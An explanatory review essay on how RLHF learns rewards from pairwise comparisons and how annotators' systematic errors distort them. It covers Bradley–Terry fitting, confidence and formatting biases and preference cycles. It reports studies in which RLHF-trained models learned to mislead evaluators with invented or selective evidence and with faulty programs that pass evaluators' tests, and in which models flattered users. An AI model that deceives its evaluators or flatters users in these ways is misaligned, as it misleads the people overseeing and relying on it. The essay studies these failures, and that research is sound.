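# Whether human pairwise comparisons reveal underlying values when choices contain systematic errors

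## How are values supposed to be learned from pairwise comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, most often a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. These judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. Most people can still tell which of two explanations is clearer.

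Treating such choices as evidence of values relies on an older idea from economics. A person's values shape her preferences, which shape her choices, so an observer can reason backwards from her choices to what economists call revealed preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace RLHF to this tradition and dispute much of it, including the premise that preferences represent values adequately. A narrower problem is that choices don't always match preferences. People sometimes pick an output they would have rejected after a closer look, and they can repeatedly err in the same direction.

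### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no ready-made reward, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

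Five years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that annotators had written, which gave them a reasonable starting model for the three steps that followed.

The first step was to collect comparisons. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. Each ranking yields one comparison for every pair of outputs, so ranking four outputs gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

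The researchers then fitted a reward model to those comparisons. This was a language model modified to take a prompt and an output and return a single number. They trained it until the outputs annotators chose tended to score higher than the rejected ones.

In the last step they trained the policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves general language skills, the policy π maximises

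$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y on prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model π₀. The optimisation strength τ sets how hard training pushes towards high reward: a large τ makes the penalty for moving away small. No annotator judges the answers during this step, because the reward model has taken the annotator's place.

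The method worked well by the researchers' own standard. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and annotators who had supplied no training data showed much the same preferences. But the main measure was again annotators' choices, so if the annotators shared a mistaken habit, a model that catered to it would have scored better.

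### Why comparisons and not scores

A developer could instead ask people to grade each output from 1 to 10. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also used a simulated judge that knew each task's true reward to test whether learning from comparisons worked as well as learning from the true rewards. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better. A further reason to use comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert describes as a core intuition of the field in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

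However, a comparison shows only that the annotator judged one output better than the other, and both may be wrong. Annotators sometimes also rate how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. A single comparison then doesn't show how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, so developers have to infer this from how often people choose one output over another.

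### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to extract it is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a positive strength p, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the total strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Lambert derives the form that reward models use. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's term. The result is

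$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the reward gap, r_A − r_B, enters the formula.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the reward gap between them. If annotators choose A three times out of four, the odds of A are 3 to 1, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Even odds give a gap of 0, and odds of 1 to 3 give −1.1. A gap of 1 means that annotators choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

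To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all comparisons. The loss is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. For one pair that many annotators have compared, the best fit is the score gap whose predicted win rate equals the observed win rate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that minimising this loss brings the predicted choice probabilities as close as the model allows to those in the data. The two match exactly when the data have the Bradley–Terry form and the reward model is flexible enough to express it. The fitting therefore estimates how people choose, but it does not test the separate assumption that their choices express their values.

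Because only the differences between scores matter, the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. Scores of 2.0 and 1.5 predict the same choices as scores of 102.0 and 101.5. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare only outputs that answer the same prompt. A score of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and a high score shows only that annotators tend to prefer an output to the others for the same prompt, not that the output is good. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers written by annotators averaged zero.

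### Noise and the rationality parameter

Annotators get tired, misread and click the wrong button. To describe how closely their choices follow the reward gap, researchers add a rationality parameter, β:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this formula as one case of a general account that treats many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrations to switching a robot off, as approximately rational choices. At β = 0, the annotator is equally likely to pick either output. In the limit of infinite β, she always picks the output with the higher reward, so each comparison becomes a strict constraint on the scores.

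The plain Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1. That is partly a matter of necessity, because β multiplies the gap: a gap of 1.0 with β = 0.5 produces the same choices as a gap of 0.5 with β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers need a known reward function for calibration before they can estimate β at all. (Many papers also use the letter β for the size of the KL penalty. That quantity is 1/τ and has nothing to do with annotators.)

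The parameter β describes noise, meaning error with no consistent direction. Noise pulls every win rate towards 50% but never past it, so the better output still wins more often than it loses. Christiano and colleagues treated error similarly, assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Under that assumption, a win rate of 62% becomes 61%.

Systematic error, or bias, pushes choices in a consistent direction. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise and so does not account for bias. They illustrate bias with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller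 who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Because most people make the same mistake, asking more of them would not correct it.

### What the annotator meant to prefer

A choice is an error if it departs from the annotator's intended preference, which is the judgment she would give if she applied the standard she means to apply, had the relevant facts in mind, and did not make the error in question. In Linda's case the standard is probability, and someone who sees that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller will usually withdraw her first answer. Horter and colleagues aim to learn nearly the same thing, the preference a person would express if the bias were absent.

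A person's intended preference is easy to confuse with the choice she makes or with what is good for her. Suppose a smoker asks a model where to find cheaper tobacco and compares two answers. One is short and correct. The other is long and fluent but names a shop that closed years ago. She does not notice the error and chooses the long answer. Her intended preference is for the short one, because she wanted a shop that was still open. Perhaps neither answer is good for her, since she would be better off if she stopped smoking.

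Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly distinguishes revealed preferences from the preferences a person would have if she were rational and informed, and both from her interests or well-being. Gabriel argues that even a fully informed person can want something that harms her. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates the preferences that would make sense of someone's actions from "normative preferences", which represent her actual interests, and describes conditions that make the two more likely to diverge. Correcting a smoker's mistake about the shop is a much more modest aim than correcting her wish to smoke. Even the modest aim takes more than observation because, as Gabriel points out, anyone who wants informed preferences has to filter the preferences people actually show, and needs a source for that filter.

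Disagreement between people is a different problem from error. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement was surely due to carelessness, but careful people can also disagree because they value different things, and correcting their mistakes would not change that. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that attributes disagreement to ambiguity, interpretation and plural values as well as to measurement error. Agreement does not prove that a judgment is sound either, since a shared bias makes annotators agree more.

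In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say the procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They consider this a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which averages out. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse output plausibly meet these conditions. When errors are systematic, the task no longer captures annotators' preferences accurately, and Ghafouri and colleagues also doubt that annotators have a preference to capture on many questions about values.

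### Why more data does not help

A small calculation shows how the effects of noise and bias differ. Suppose output A is better than output B by 0.5, by the standard the annotators mean to apply, but B is longer. In the biased case, the annotators unintentionally add 1.0 to B for its length, so they act on a gap of −0.5. Length is a realistic example because Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases. The last column gives the gap that a plain Bradley–Terry fit, with β set to 1, would estimate with unlimited data.

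| Annotators | β | Gap they act on | A wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Unbiased, noisier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 0.25 |
| Biased towards length | 1 | −0.5 | 38% | −0.5 |
| Biased towards length, noisier | 0.5 | −0.5 | 44% | −0.25 |

Extra noise halves the fitted gap but doesn't change its sign. With 100 comparisons from the noisier unbiased group, B would come out ahead by chance roughly one time in ten. With 1,000 comparisons, that would almost never happen. Because noise averages out in this way, developers can work with annotators who are individually unreliable.

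Bias reverses the sign of the estimated gap, which no positive value of β could do, because a true gap of 0.5 would still give A a win rate above 50%. For the biased annotators with β = 1, the standard error of the estimated gap, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is about 0.21 after 100 comparisons and about 0.0065 after 100,000. The estimate becomes more than 30 times as precise, but it centers on −0.5 when the right answer is +0.5. The larger sample also removes almost all of the slight chance that luck would put A ahead.

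A developer who saw only the choices could not tell that the result is wrong, and would conclude with great confidence that people prefer B. What do comparisons reveal about people's values when the choices contain errors of this kind, and how much of the intended preference can a correction restore?

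## What systematic mistakes do people make when they compare model outputs?

Calling a choice a mistake takes evidence from outside the comparison, and researchers can get it in three ways.

One way to identify a mistake is to check the choice against a known truth. If annotators were trying to pick the program that works, and a test shows that their choice fails, they made a mistake.

An experiment can vary one attribute of a response, such as tone, while holding the content fixed. If people's choices change, the attribute caused the change. This may reflect a real preference, because the attribute may be part of what people want. Many readers find a list easier to follow than a paragraph with the same facts, and someone who likes longer answers may want the detail. The experiment reveals a mistake only if the attribute has no bearing on what the annotators were trying to judge. For example,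 if they were judging accuracy and a confident tone changed their choices, that would be a mistake, because tone doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

The remaining way to identify a mistake is to ask the annotator again. If she changes her choice after she has had more time or someone has pointed out a fact she missed, then her first choice was wrong by her own standard. This method comes closest to the definition of intended preference because nobody else has to decide what she should care about.

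### Tone, length and formatting

The best evidence on surface attributes concerns confidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Paid annotators marked each output for factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked about 60 outputs of each kind themselves. The table excludes refusals.

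| Instructed tone | Annotators found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As outputs became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the annotators found fewer. The researchers' error rate rose from 12.5% for hesitant outputs to 24.6% for assertive ones. The annotators' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for hesitant outputs, but less than a tenth of it, at 2.2%, for assertive ones. Using this comparison to judge the annotators' accuracy depends on the researchers' own marks being sound, and they concede that those marks are not strictly unbiased. With so few outputs, the rise in the researchers' rate could partly be chance, but chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

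The instructions changed the outputs' length as well as their tone. Hesitant outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Annotators should therefore have marked fewer errors in them, but they marked more.

These annotators marked errors rather than choosing between outputs, but anyone who misses an error can't penalize an output for it. A different group's overall quality ratings also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). That correlation alone would show little, since good answers may well sound more confident.

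The case that people overvalue length is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, as one would expect if readers want full answers without padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that mainly one attribute changed, to isolate its effect from that of the content. The five attributes were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each attribute, with three judgments per pair. Averaged over the five attributes, their choices leaned slightly against the version with more of the attribute (a correlation of −0.12).

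So the padding and jargon mostly didn't sway these people. They may have been more careful than typical annotators, because the researchers asked them to justify every choice in writing. Some of the rewriting was also clumsy. One longer version replaced "reduces stress" with "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress", which a reader could reject for its wording alone.

People favoured lists about as much as reward models did. In 2,500 pairs from existing preference data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one output had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

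Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found the same taste with a different method. They trained a neural network to identify how the two outputs in a pair tend to differ, then measured which differences predict people's choices in seven datasets, adjusting for length. In one dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an output's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points, though they estimate that 18% of that dataset's annotators prefer paragraphs. This taste seems to vary from person to person, and neither study gives reason to think that people who like lists would change their minds on reflection.

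### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators encourage it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of outputs from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which paid annotators chose the more helpful output. GPT-4 compared the outputs in each pair on 23 attributes, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether the output matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each attribute changes an output's odds of being chosen when the others stay the same.

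A regression on 23 attributes of the outputs predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data, so these attributes capture much of what is predictable about the choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which output annotators chose, although sounding authoritative was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful outputs were also more likely to be chosen. No attribute changed an output's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

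Users are often right, so annotators who choose the output that agrees with the user aren't necessarily making a mistake. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade both how far each output agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the output that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%. The rest were ties. Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable output 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 52% in Community Alignment.

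Much of the preference for more agreeable outputs is reasonable. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable output led by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Results varied by dataset when the user was wrong, which is the case that matters here. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the more agreeable output led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

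The Chatbot Arena figure is decent evidence that some users reward agreement when they shouldn't, but not proof, because the two outputs also differed in other ways and a moral claim is harder to check than a fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the setting matters, since Chatbot Arena users vote for whatever they personally like, while the Community Alignment project may have made its annotators more reflective.

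People may find agreement harder to resist when the advice is about themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports an experiment on personal conflicts in which people rated the quality of sycophantic advice 0.38 points higher than other advice. They also trusted it more and were more likely to say they would seek it again. Sycophantic advice left them more convinced that they had been in the right (by 1.08 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.53 points).

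Whether this is an error depends on what the person wanted. If she wanted an honest outside view, she made a mistake by rating flattery more highly, but if she wanted comfort, she did not. An experiment can't vary the agreement while holding the content fixed, because here the agreement is the content, and the ratings include no independent check on who was right in each conflict. Her reluctance to make amends may well be bad for her, but that concerns her interests, not her intended preference.

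Bharadwaj and colleagues found no preference for sycophantic answers when people compared answers side by side. The queries expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, and people chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time. This may be because the opinions were not the raters' own. Flattery may also be easier to discount when a plain answer is next to it.

### Flaws that annotators can't see

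Annotators sometimes choose the wrong output because they lack the time or knowledge to find its flaw, not because of style or flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each one, five annotators chose between an output that argued for the belief and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The annotators made 1,330 comparisons in total, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

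The annotators tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the language model Claude 2 was more likely to call true. Choosing the false output was a mistake, except perhaps for a few claims that the researchers admit may be true. The annotators did not necessarily hold the false belief themselves, so the experiment shows that arguments can persuade people of falsehoods but provides little evidence about whether people like to hear that they are right. The test was also severe, because the researchers instructed a model to deceive, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception and used the one that a reward model scored highest.

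Ordinary annotators often have more help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a project that encouraged its more than 6,400 annotators to search the internet. But this may not be enough, since the annotators in the assertiveness experiment had similar instructions and still missed most of the factual errors. The HelpSteer3 project also dropped items on which annotators disagreed widely, which removes some noise but keeps any error the annotators share.

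Even when someone spots a factual error, it may not affect the overall verdict much. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors in 900 outputs while a different group rated the same outputs for quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. Either the quality raters missed these errors or they noticed them and didn't much mind, and only missing them would be a mistake.

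In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after the model is trained with RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers knew the right answers because other people had worked out the reading questions without a time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

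| Task | Source of the reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgments on the same kind of task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised people's approval rate for outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers to the two-choice reading questions 65% or 70% of the time (last column). This suggests bias rather than noise, because carelessness alone would not raise that rate above 50%.

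Evaluators tried at least as hard after the model's RLHF training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited invented or selective evidence that evaluators found more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote for them.

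The time limit matters a great deal because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. Wen and colleagues reply that much crowdsourced feedback comes from people who spend only a minute or so on each item. A more important limitation for studying comparisons is that people judged one output at a time. Seeing a second output with a different answer might have alerted them to the flaw, and the researchers suggest testing whether other forms of feedback work better.

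### Order, fatigue and expertise

There is less evidence about mistakes that come from the annotator's circumstances. Hosking and colleagues did find that when annotators checked for a list of errors first, their overall ratings followed those errors more closely. Annotators' first impressions also seemed to affect their other judgments. When shown an answer to the wrong question, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factually accurate, even though an irrelevant answer can still be accurate.

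Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure as a known problem because hurried annotators may fall back on superficial features. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that fatigue and distress from stressful working conditions could push many annotators' choices in the same direction. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements yet. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, with less from people who compare outputs.

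Expertise surely helps, but these experiments don't show how much. Wen and colleagues did not compare people with different levels of skill. The gap between annotators and researchers in the assertiveness experiment could equally reflect expertise or how long each group spent checking.

### How large and how general are the mistakes?

The Bradley–Terry model converts several of these effects to reward gaps, which makes them comparable. If the more agreeable output wins 59% of the time, agreement corresponds to a gap of about 0.36. The largest effect in the regression by Sharma and colleagues, 6 percentage points, corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 when two outputs are otherwise equal. The preference for list-style structure in existing data corresponds to a gap of about 0.64.

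Even if the whole agreement effect were error, which it surely isn't, a bias of 0.36 would make annotators favour the worse output only when the better one would otherwise have won less than 59% of comparisons. So on average this bias changes which output is favoured only when the comparison is close. Hidden flaws are much more serious, because an annotator who can't see the flaw may not regard the comparison as close.

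These effects vary between groups of people, so a developer who measures a bias in one group of annotators can't assume that another group shares it. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, whereas annotators in HH-RLHF and in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contentious topics, disliked them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that votes from a public arena showed no apparent preference for polite outputs, unlike the other human datasets it examined.

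Votes can also look like mistakes when they aren't. The largest effect Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena was that refusing a request lowered an output's win rate by 31 points, often because users preferred an unsafe answer. They call such votes misaligned. But a user who wants a harmful request fulfilled and votes for the output that fulfils it has reported his preference accurately. Other people may have good reason to overrule him, but the reason can't be that he made an error.

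In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an output's win rate by 34 points. The researchers attribute this to sustainability being irrelevant to those conversations. Hostility to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers and ran no experiment on the annotators, their results alone cannot show which choices were wrong.

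The evidence of systematic mistakes is strongest on factual questions, where a researcher can look up the answer, and weakest on matters of taste. Asking people to reconsider their choices would help most with taste, but the experiments on assertiveness, misconceptions, rewritten answers and time-limited judging did not include that step.

Much of the evidence for some familiar claims comes from language models used in place of human annotators. Testing the claim that people prefer longer answers requires separating length from completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this by comparing answers with padded versions, and complete answers with shortened ones. Three of the five judges favoured padding and one leaned slightly against it, but all five were language models. *AudioJudge* (2025) states that people prefer longer answers when the content is equal, but its own tests of length and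 answer order used only models. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts the argument that longer answers win because they carry more information, but that argument also comes from work on model judges.

Language model judges are poor substitutes for people in studying the preference for sycophantic answers. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave both the same pairs, people chose the sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while the models chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

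## What does a reward model learn from mistaken comparisons?

Some mistakes produce choices that a reward model's scores can match perfectly, so the model learns the mistake as part of the reward. When mistakes produce choices that no scores can match, training can only find the closest fit.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choice probabilities, meaning the one with the smallest average KL divergence from them. For a single pair of outputs, the KL divergence is the extra penalty for predicting choices with the model's win rate instead of the true one. If annotators choose A over B 62% of the time, the penalty is zero only when the model predicts 62%. The penalty is about 0.03 for a prediction of 50%, and about 0.28 for a prediction of 90%, which strongly favors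 A even though annotators often choose B.

The average counts each pair in proportion to how often annotators compared it. This weighting doesn't matter if one set of scores fits every pair. If none does, fitting favors accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones. Two developers could then hire the same annotators, show them different mixes of pairs, and end up with different rewards.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result with simulated choices among 16 items. They used two sets of choice probabilities that had the same closest Bradley–Terry model, but only one set had the Bradley–Terry form itself. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the models fitted to each set approached the same scores. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the Bradley–Terry assumption held, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points where it was false.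 Much of the 6.6-point error would remain however many comparisons they added.

In this simulation, the closest model has the right scores by design. This isn't guaranteed with real annotators, so how good the closest model is depends on what kinds of mistakes they make.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes annotators who have limited attention and spend it unevenly. The log-odds of choosing output i over output j are

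$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)$$

R is the reward an output deserves by the standard the annotator is supposed to apply, once she has taken in everything relevant. This is close to her intended preference. The multiplier β, which Xing calls attention, is the rationality parameter again, but it can now differ from pair to pair. The default term η is a lean towards one output for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a liking for a familiar format.

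The formula is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which each unit of information takes effort to absorb and people stop when more isn't worth the effort. In the theory, β is one divided by the effort per unit, so attention is low where checking is hard. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description that the theory motivates but does not strictly imply.

A nearly even split between two outputs can mean that they are about equally good or that evaluators missed a large difference. Two summaries that differ by a few words might have a true gap of 0.1 and receive full attention (β = 1). Two programs, one with a security hole that would take an hour to find, might have a true gap of 2 and receive almost no attention (β = 0.05). The log-odds are 0.1 for both pairs, so evaluators choose the better output 52.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit to either pair alone gives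 a reward gap of 0.1, which is right for the summaries but far too small for the programs.

Collecting more votes on the programs would be expensive and wouldn't fix this. By Xing's lower bound, when the log-odds are 0.1, it takes at least 325 comparisons to determine which output people choose more often with at most a 5% chance of error. Even then, the developer knows only the product of attention and gap. Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and default, and finds that response times provide some of the missing information. The pairs that matter most for safety are plausibly the ones where the difference is hard to see, so Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on those pairs.

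### Mistakes that fit perfectly

If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, β only rescales the reward, as noise did in the first section. Halving the reward changes the trained policy in the same way as halving the optimisation strength τ, so a developer can compensate by doubling τ.

Now suppose annotators have a default that attaches to each output. They might like bulleted lists, say, so that every list gets a bonus b whatever it is compared with. The default in a comparison is then the difference between two bonuses, and the fitted score is

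$$r_i = \beta R_i + b_i$$

These scores reproduce the annotators' choices exactly. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, attention is 1 throughout, and only C is a list, which earns it a bonus of 1.5. The fit gives scores of 2, 1 and 1.5, which puts C above B. A developer who examined the fit would find nothing wrong, and changing the mix of pairs would not change the scores.

The length bias in the first section's worked example behaves this way. Xing's formula complicates this because attention multiplies the true gap but does not change the default. If attention in the list example falls from 1 to 0.2, the scores become 0.4, 0.2 and 1.5, and C beats both of the better outputs. So a liking for lists would decide only the close comparisons for careful annotators, but might decide most comparisons for hurried ones.

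### When no scores can fit

Unequal attention causes a different problem. In a Bradley–Terry model the log-odds are differences between scores, so they must cancel around any loop:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

Xing shows that some set of scores fits the observed log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared outputs. A non-zero sum is called a cycle, even if the majority preferences don't form a circle. For example, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, but the log-odds of A over C may still differ from the sum of the log-odds of A over B and B over C.

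Xing gives an example with no default and three outputs, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds of choosing the better output are ε for A against B, ε for A against C, and 5ε for B against C, where ε is small. The table uses ε = 0.4, at which Xing reports that the result still holds. The last column comes from the best fit when annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

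| Pair | True gap | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Better output wins | Fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

A pattern like this might arise if B and C were the same essay, except that C had one visibly garbled paragraph, and A was organised so differently that it was hard to compare with either.

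The majority is correct in every pair, but no single set of scores fits all three win rates. A beats B by 0.4 in log-odds and B beats C by 2.0, so consistent scores would have A beat C by 2.4, a win rate of 92%. A beats C only 60% of the time, so the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.0 instead of zero. The best fit gives scores of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, which ranks B above A even though the majority prefers A.

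The reward model ranks B above A because B's lopsided win over C raises B's score, and A has no lopsided win. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks outputs by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, which averages 64%.

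When the log-odds are small there is also a simple condition for the reversal. With three equally common pairs, the fit spreads the discrepancy around the loop evenly, taking a third of it from each. The fitted gap between A and B is therefore

$$\ell_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} - \ell_{AC})$$

This is negative, so that B ranks above A, exactly when

$$\ell_{BC} > 2\,\ell_{AB} + \ell_{AC}$$

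In Xing's example the left side is 5ε and the right side is 3ε, so the condition holds. The fitted gap is −2ε/3, which matches Xing's scores of 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B.

The learned ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If annotators had compared A with B 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the reward model would have ranked A narrowly first at ε = 0.4, even with the same choice probabilities.

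*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator judges each comparison, as often happens in practice. This is probably a weaker objection to the example than it seems, because with one judgment per pair, the majority is whatever that annotator chose, and in the example she would choose B over A 40% of the time.

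### Do real votes contain cycles?

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between 64 language models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes, covering 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores could reproduce and a cyclic remainder.

The cyclic remainder made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared log-odds and weighted by the number of votes. Chance alone would produce some of that, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty. Under that model, the probability of a share of at least 4.2% was 0.008.

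A single score per model doesn't fully describe these votes, but it comes very close. Using the best-fitting scores instead of the observed win rates loses 0.0034 bits per vote, and Xing estimates that less than half of this would remain after allowing for sampling noise. (A fair coin toss carries one bit.) The finding also depends somewhat on how ties, which were 31% of the votes, are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the result disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes.

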